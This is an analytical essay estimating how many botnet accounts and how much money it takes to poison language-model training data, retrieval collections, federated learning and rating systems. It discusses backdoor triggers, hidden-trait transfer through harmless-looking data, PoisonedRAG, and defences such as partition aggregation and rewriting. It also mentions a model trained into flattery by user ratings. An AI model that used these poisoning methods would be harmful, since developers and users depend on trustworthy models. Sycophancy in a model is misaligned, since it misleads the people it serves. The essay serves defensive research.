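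The memorisation task is the closest to what a botnet faces. If all *m* subjects are equally common, each has *N*/*m* honest examples, and the lethal dose is proportional to that number. An attacker who targets a village with 100 honest mentions would need roughly 100 false ones, whether the training set contained a million examples or a billion. The collective-action bound supports this, as does the digit experiment, in which two Sybils outweighed the one honest client that had any 1s.

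The conjecture describes an attacker who can remove honest examples as well as add false ones, but a botnet can normally only add them. It also considers attacks on only one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture therefore overestimates the effect of attacks on a model's overall quality, because false examples that make the model wrong on one input may not make it wrong on others.

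The conjecture is compatible with the 250-document result, even though the lethal dose grows with *N* and the number of documents needed for a hidden trigger did not, because the conjecture is about the best possible defence, which ordinary training lacks. Deep Partition Aggregation, which comes close to that defence in theory, splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part. Wang and colleagues helped the separate models learn from less data by training them on altered copies of the images. The defence then tolerated about twice as many poisoned examples on small photographs and three times as many on traffic signs as it did without this change, at similar accuracy.

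In principle, 250 poisoned documents could not change the majority vote of 501 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, if the 251 models trained without those documents agreed. But dividing the largest training set in the 250-document study into 501 parts would leave each model about 500 million tokens, far too few to train a good language model.

Honest data can also help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

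Clarke and colleagues think the model linked the hidden trait to the name, rather than to the task of listing numbers, because the ordinary lists showed the same task without the name or the trait. Clean data unrelated to the task weakened the effect.

More poisoned data did not always help the attack either. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the German answers were most common when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were. But the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 poisoned examples among about 20,000 clean ones made a model answer like someone from the 19th century 77% of the time, while 100 poisoned examples did so only 8% of the time.

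These were fine-tuning experiments, and it is unclear how often the same thing happens with ordinary web text. But they show that an attacker's data can look harmless when tested on its own. For a targeted change, such as a false claim about a company, honest text that contradicts the claim should still weaken the attack.

### How the system combines contributions

The effect of honest data on the number of accounts an attacker needs depends on the system. On leaderboards, and in federated learning with a limit on update size, the number rises roughly in proportion to the amount of honest data. The same is true for damaging a language model's general quality, where Halder and colleagues found that the poisoned share of the data matters. It may not be true for planting a hidden trigger.

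In some systems, such as federated learning with a plain average, a very small number of contributions can decide the result. Retrieval can be almost as vulnerable, because a chatbot reads only a few documents before answering. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question. The attacker has to get those documents into the collection the chatbot searches, but they don't have to outnumber the other documents there.

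For systems that look for agreement between different groups, such as Community Notes, the number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on how varied those accounts are.

### Filters and later training

A developer can raise the number of accounts an attacker needs by lowering the inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or filtering them separately from a page's main text. If developers removed every comment, a comment botnet would add nothing to the training data, however many accounts it had. But developers would also lose a lot of useful discussion, and the botnet's operator could turn to forums or its own websites. A less drastic measure is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

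Rewriting web pages before training works particularly well against triggers. In Graf and colleagues' test, harmful answers survived rewriting on 70% of pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%. If such a backdoor also took 250 documents and a developer rewrote every page, an operator would have to post about 94,000 comments. At 63 comments per account, that would take 1,500 accounts instead of the 100 needed without rewriting.

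Later training can make extra accounts useless. After instruction tuning, the planted preference for a company was about as small with 26 million posted comments as with 260,000, so perhaps no realistic value of *R* would have preserved it. Backdoors with hidden triggers may last longer, but Souly and colleagues describe the evidence as inconclusive. They cite one study in which larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor through safety training, although its researchers planted the backdoor after pretraining.

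### Account limits and the price of an identity

If a site accepts only a few contributions from each account, the price of an account becomes most of the cost of an attack. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in the journal *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of text-message verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. Vendors sell the use of a phone number to receive the code that a website sends to each new user. The University of Cambridge published these averages for the year to July 2025:

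| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. This suggests that governments can make botnets more expensive without any change to the websites. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards to create fake accounts.

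At the US average price of 26 cents each, the 20,600 phone-verified accounts in the strictest leaderboard example would cost about $5,400, instead of the $20,600 estimated at an assumed price of $1 each. But the researchers verified fake US Facebook accounts successfully 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer also had to pay for failures, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a working account to $1.24 and the total to about $25,500.

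Demand also affects the price. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where users can see which country a phone number comes from. The study found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. A single large order might also push up prices, although vendors keep millions of US and UK verifications in stock.

An operator can also buy the contributions themselves. A 2022 study found that about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. At that rate, 6,300 comments would cost roughly $330 and 210,000 would cost $11,000. Comments on blogs and news sites may cost more or less, and a crawler may not collect them.

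These prices are for new accounts and do not include the six-month wait and rating history that Community Notes requires, or the real phone that an attacker might need for a federated learning system. Such requirements raise the cost far more than text-message verification does, but they also exclude honest newcomers.

### The size and survival of real botnets

In August 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including complaints that data centres raise electricity prices, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Axios wrote that it was unclear what X would do, while TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that the accounts were gone. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research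 Is Good Again* called this X's first public takedown in years.

Verifying 200,000 accounts on X would cost about $20,000 at the Cambridge price. With one comment each, the accounts could post almost as much text as the 250 gibberish documents contain in full. If all of them had qualified as Community Notes raters, they would have made up about 15% of all raters, within the 5% to 19% range that suppressed most of one side's notes in simulation. There is no sign that the accounts were used for either purpose.

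Other known botnets are smaller. The fox8 network had 1,140 accounts. A study reported by Odessa Journal found that each group behind an influence campaign had 5,000 to 11,000 active fake accounts. Even the fox8 network was large enough for several of the narrow attacks, such as promoting an obscure book or posting 6,300 comments.

How long AI-run accounts survive is much less certain. According to Odessa Journal, the number of active accounts per group stayed about the same between 2024 and 2026, while the volume and frequency of their posts fell by about half. Either the platforms removed few accounts or the operators replaced those they lost. The difference matters for the estimate because an operator who constantly replaces accounts may use many times more over a year than are active on any one day.

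*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed five days of activity on an artificial social network with 80 bots. Four programs controlled 20 bots each and learned from experience how to spread a message without losing accounts to an automatic detector. Each program began with five active accounts and kept 15 in reserve to replace any that the detector suspended.

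The human participants were poor at spotting these bots. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44 on a measure that combines the share of bots a person found with the share of their accusations that were right, where 1 is perfect. People aged 35 and over did better than younger ones. La Gatta and colleagues found that combining people's reports with the results of AI detectors worked better than using either alone. Only 86 people participated actively, so the differences between groups may not hold elsewhere.

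Fake accounts are easier to detect as a group than individually. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that programs for recognising AI-written text could not reliably separate the fox8 accounts from people, but that the accounts' coordination could reveal them. The method used in the Odessa Journal study caught 83% of likely fake accounts. At that rate, if a platform removed every account the method caught, a group with 11,000 accounts would still have about 1,900.

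Platforms also have to avoid banning real people. On a site with 100 million honest users, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag a million people, five times the number of accounts in X's bot farm. A developer who only wants to clean a training set can filter more strictly, because dropping an honest comment from the data doesn't harm its writer.

### Bots compared with people

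The main advantage of bots is that one person can direct them all without having to persuade or instruct volunteers. Bots can also contribute far more often than most people would. A program can easily post 63 comments, which would be a lot to ask of each of 100 volunteers.

That advantage shrinks when a site accepts one contribution per account. An operator would then need 6,300 accounts to match 6,300 people, which would still cost only $630 at 10 cents each. If the site also removed 83% of the false accounts before they could contribute, and none of the real ones, the operator would have to create about 37,000 accounts, or nearly six for every person. These would cost about $3,700, which is still cheap for a campaign but no longer trivial for one person acting alone.

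Real people often have accounts that are harder to buy in bulk, because the accounts are years old, with varied histories, real purchases and phones that pass attestation. People also write in different ways, so a filter for repeated text removes less of what they contribute. Random sampling is less effective against them because a widely shared opinion will also appear in the sample. A site also has less justification for removing them, since it set out to collect real people's opinions, including unpopular ones.

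Crowds can also more easily change a model on every subject at once. ChatGPT's users probably helped do this when their ratings encouraged flattery.

Bots may promote a view that many people already hold. X's 200 accounts joined a debate in which opposition to data centres was already widespread. In a University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Axios, 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area. A model trained on posts from that debate would probably learn the same opposition without the bots, because 200 accounts add very little to what millions of people are already writing. However, 200 accounts could supply most of the text about a single proposed data centre in a small town.
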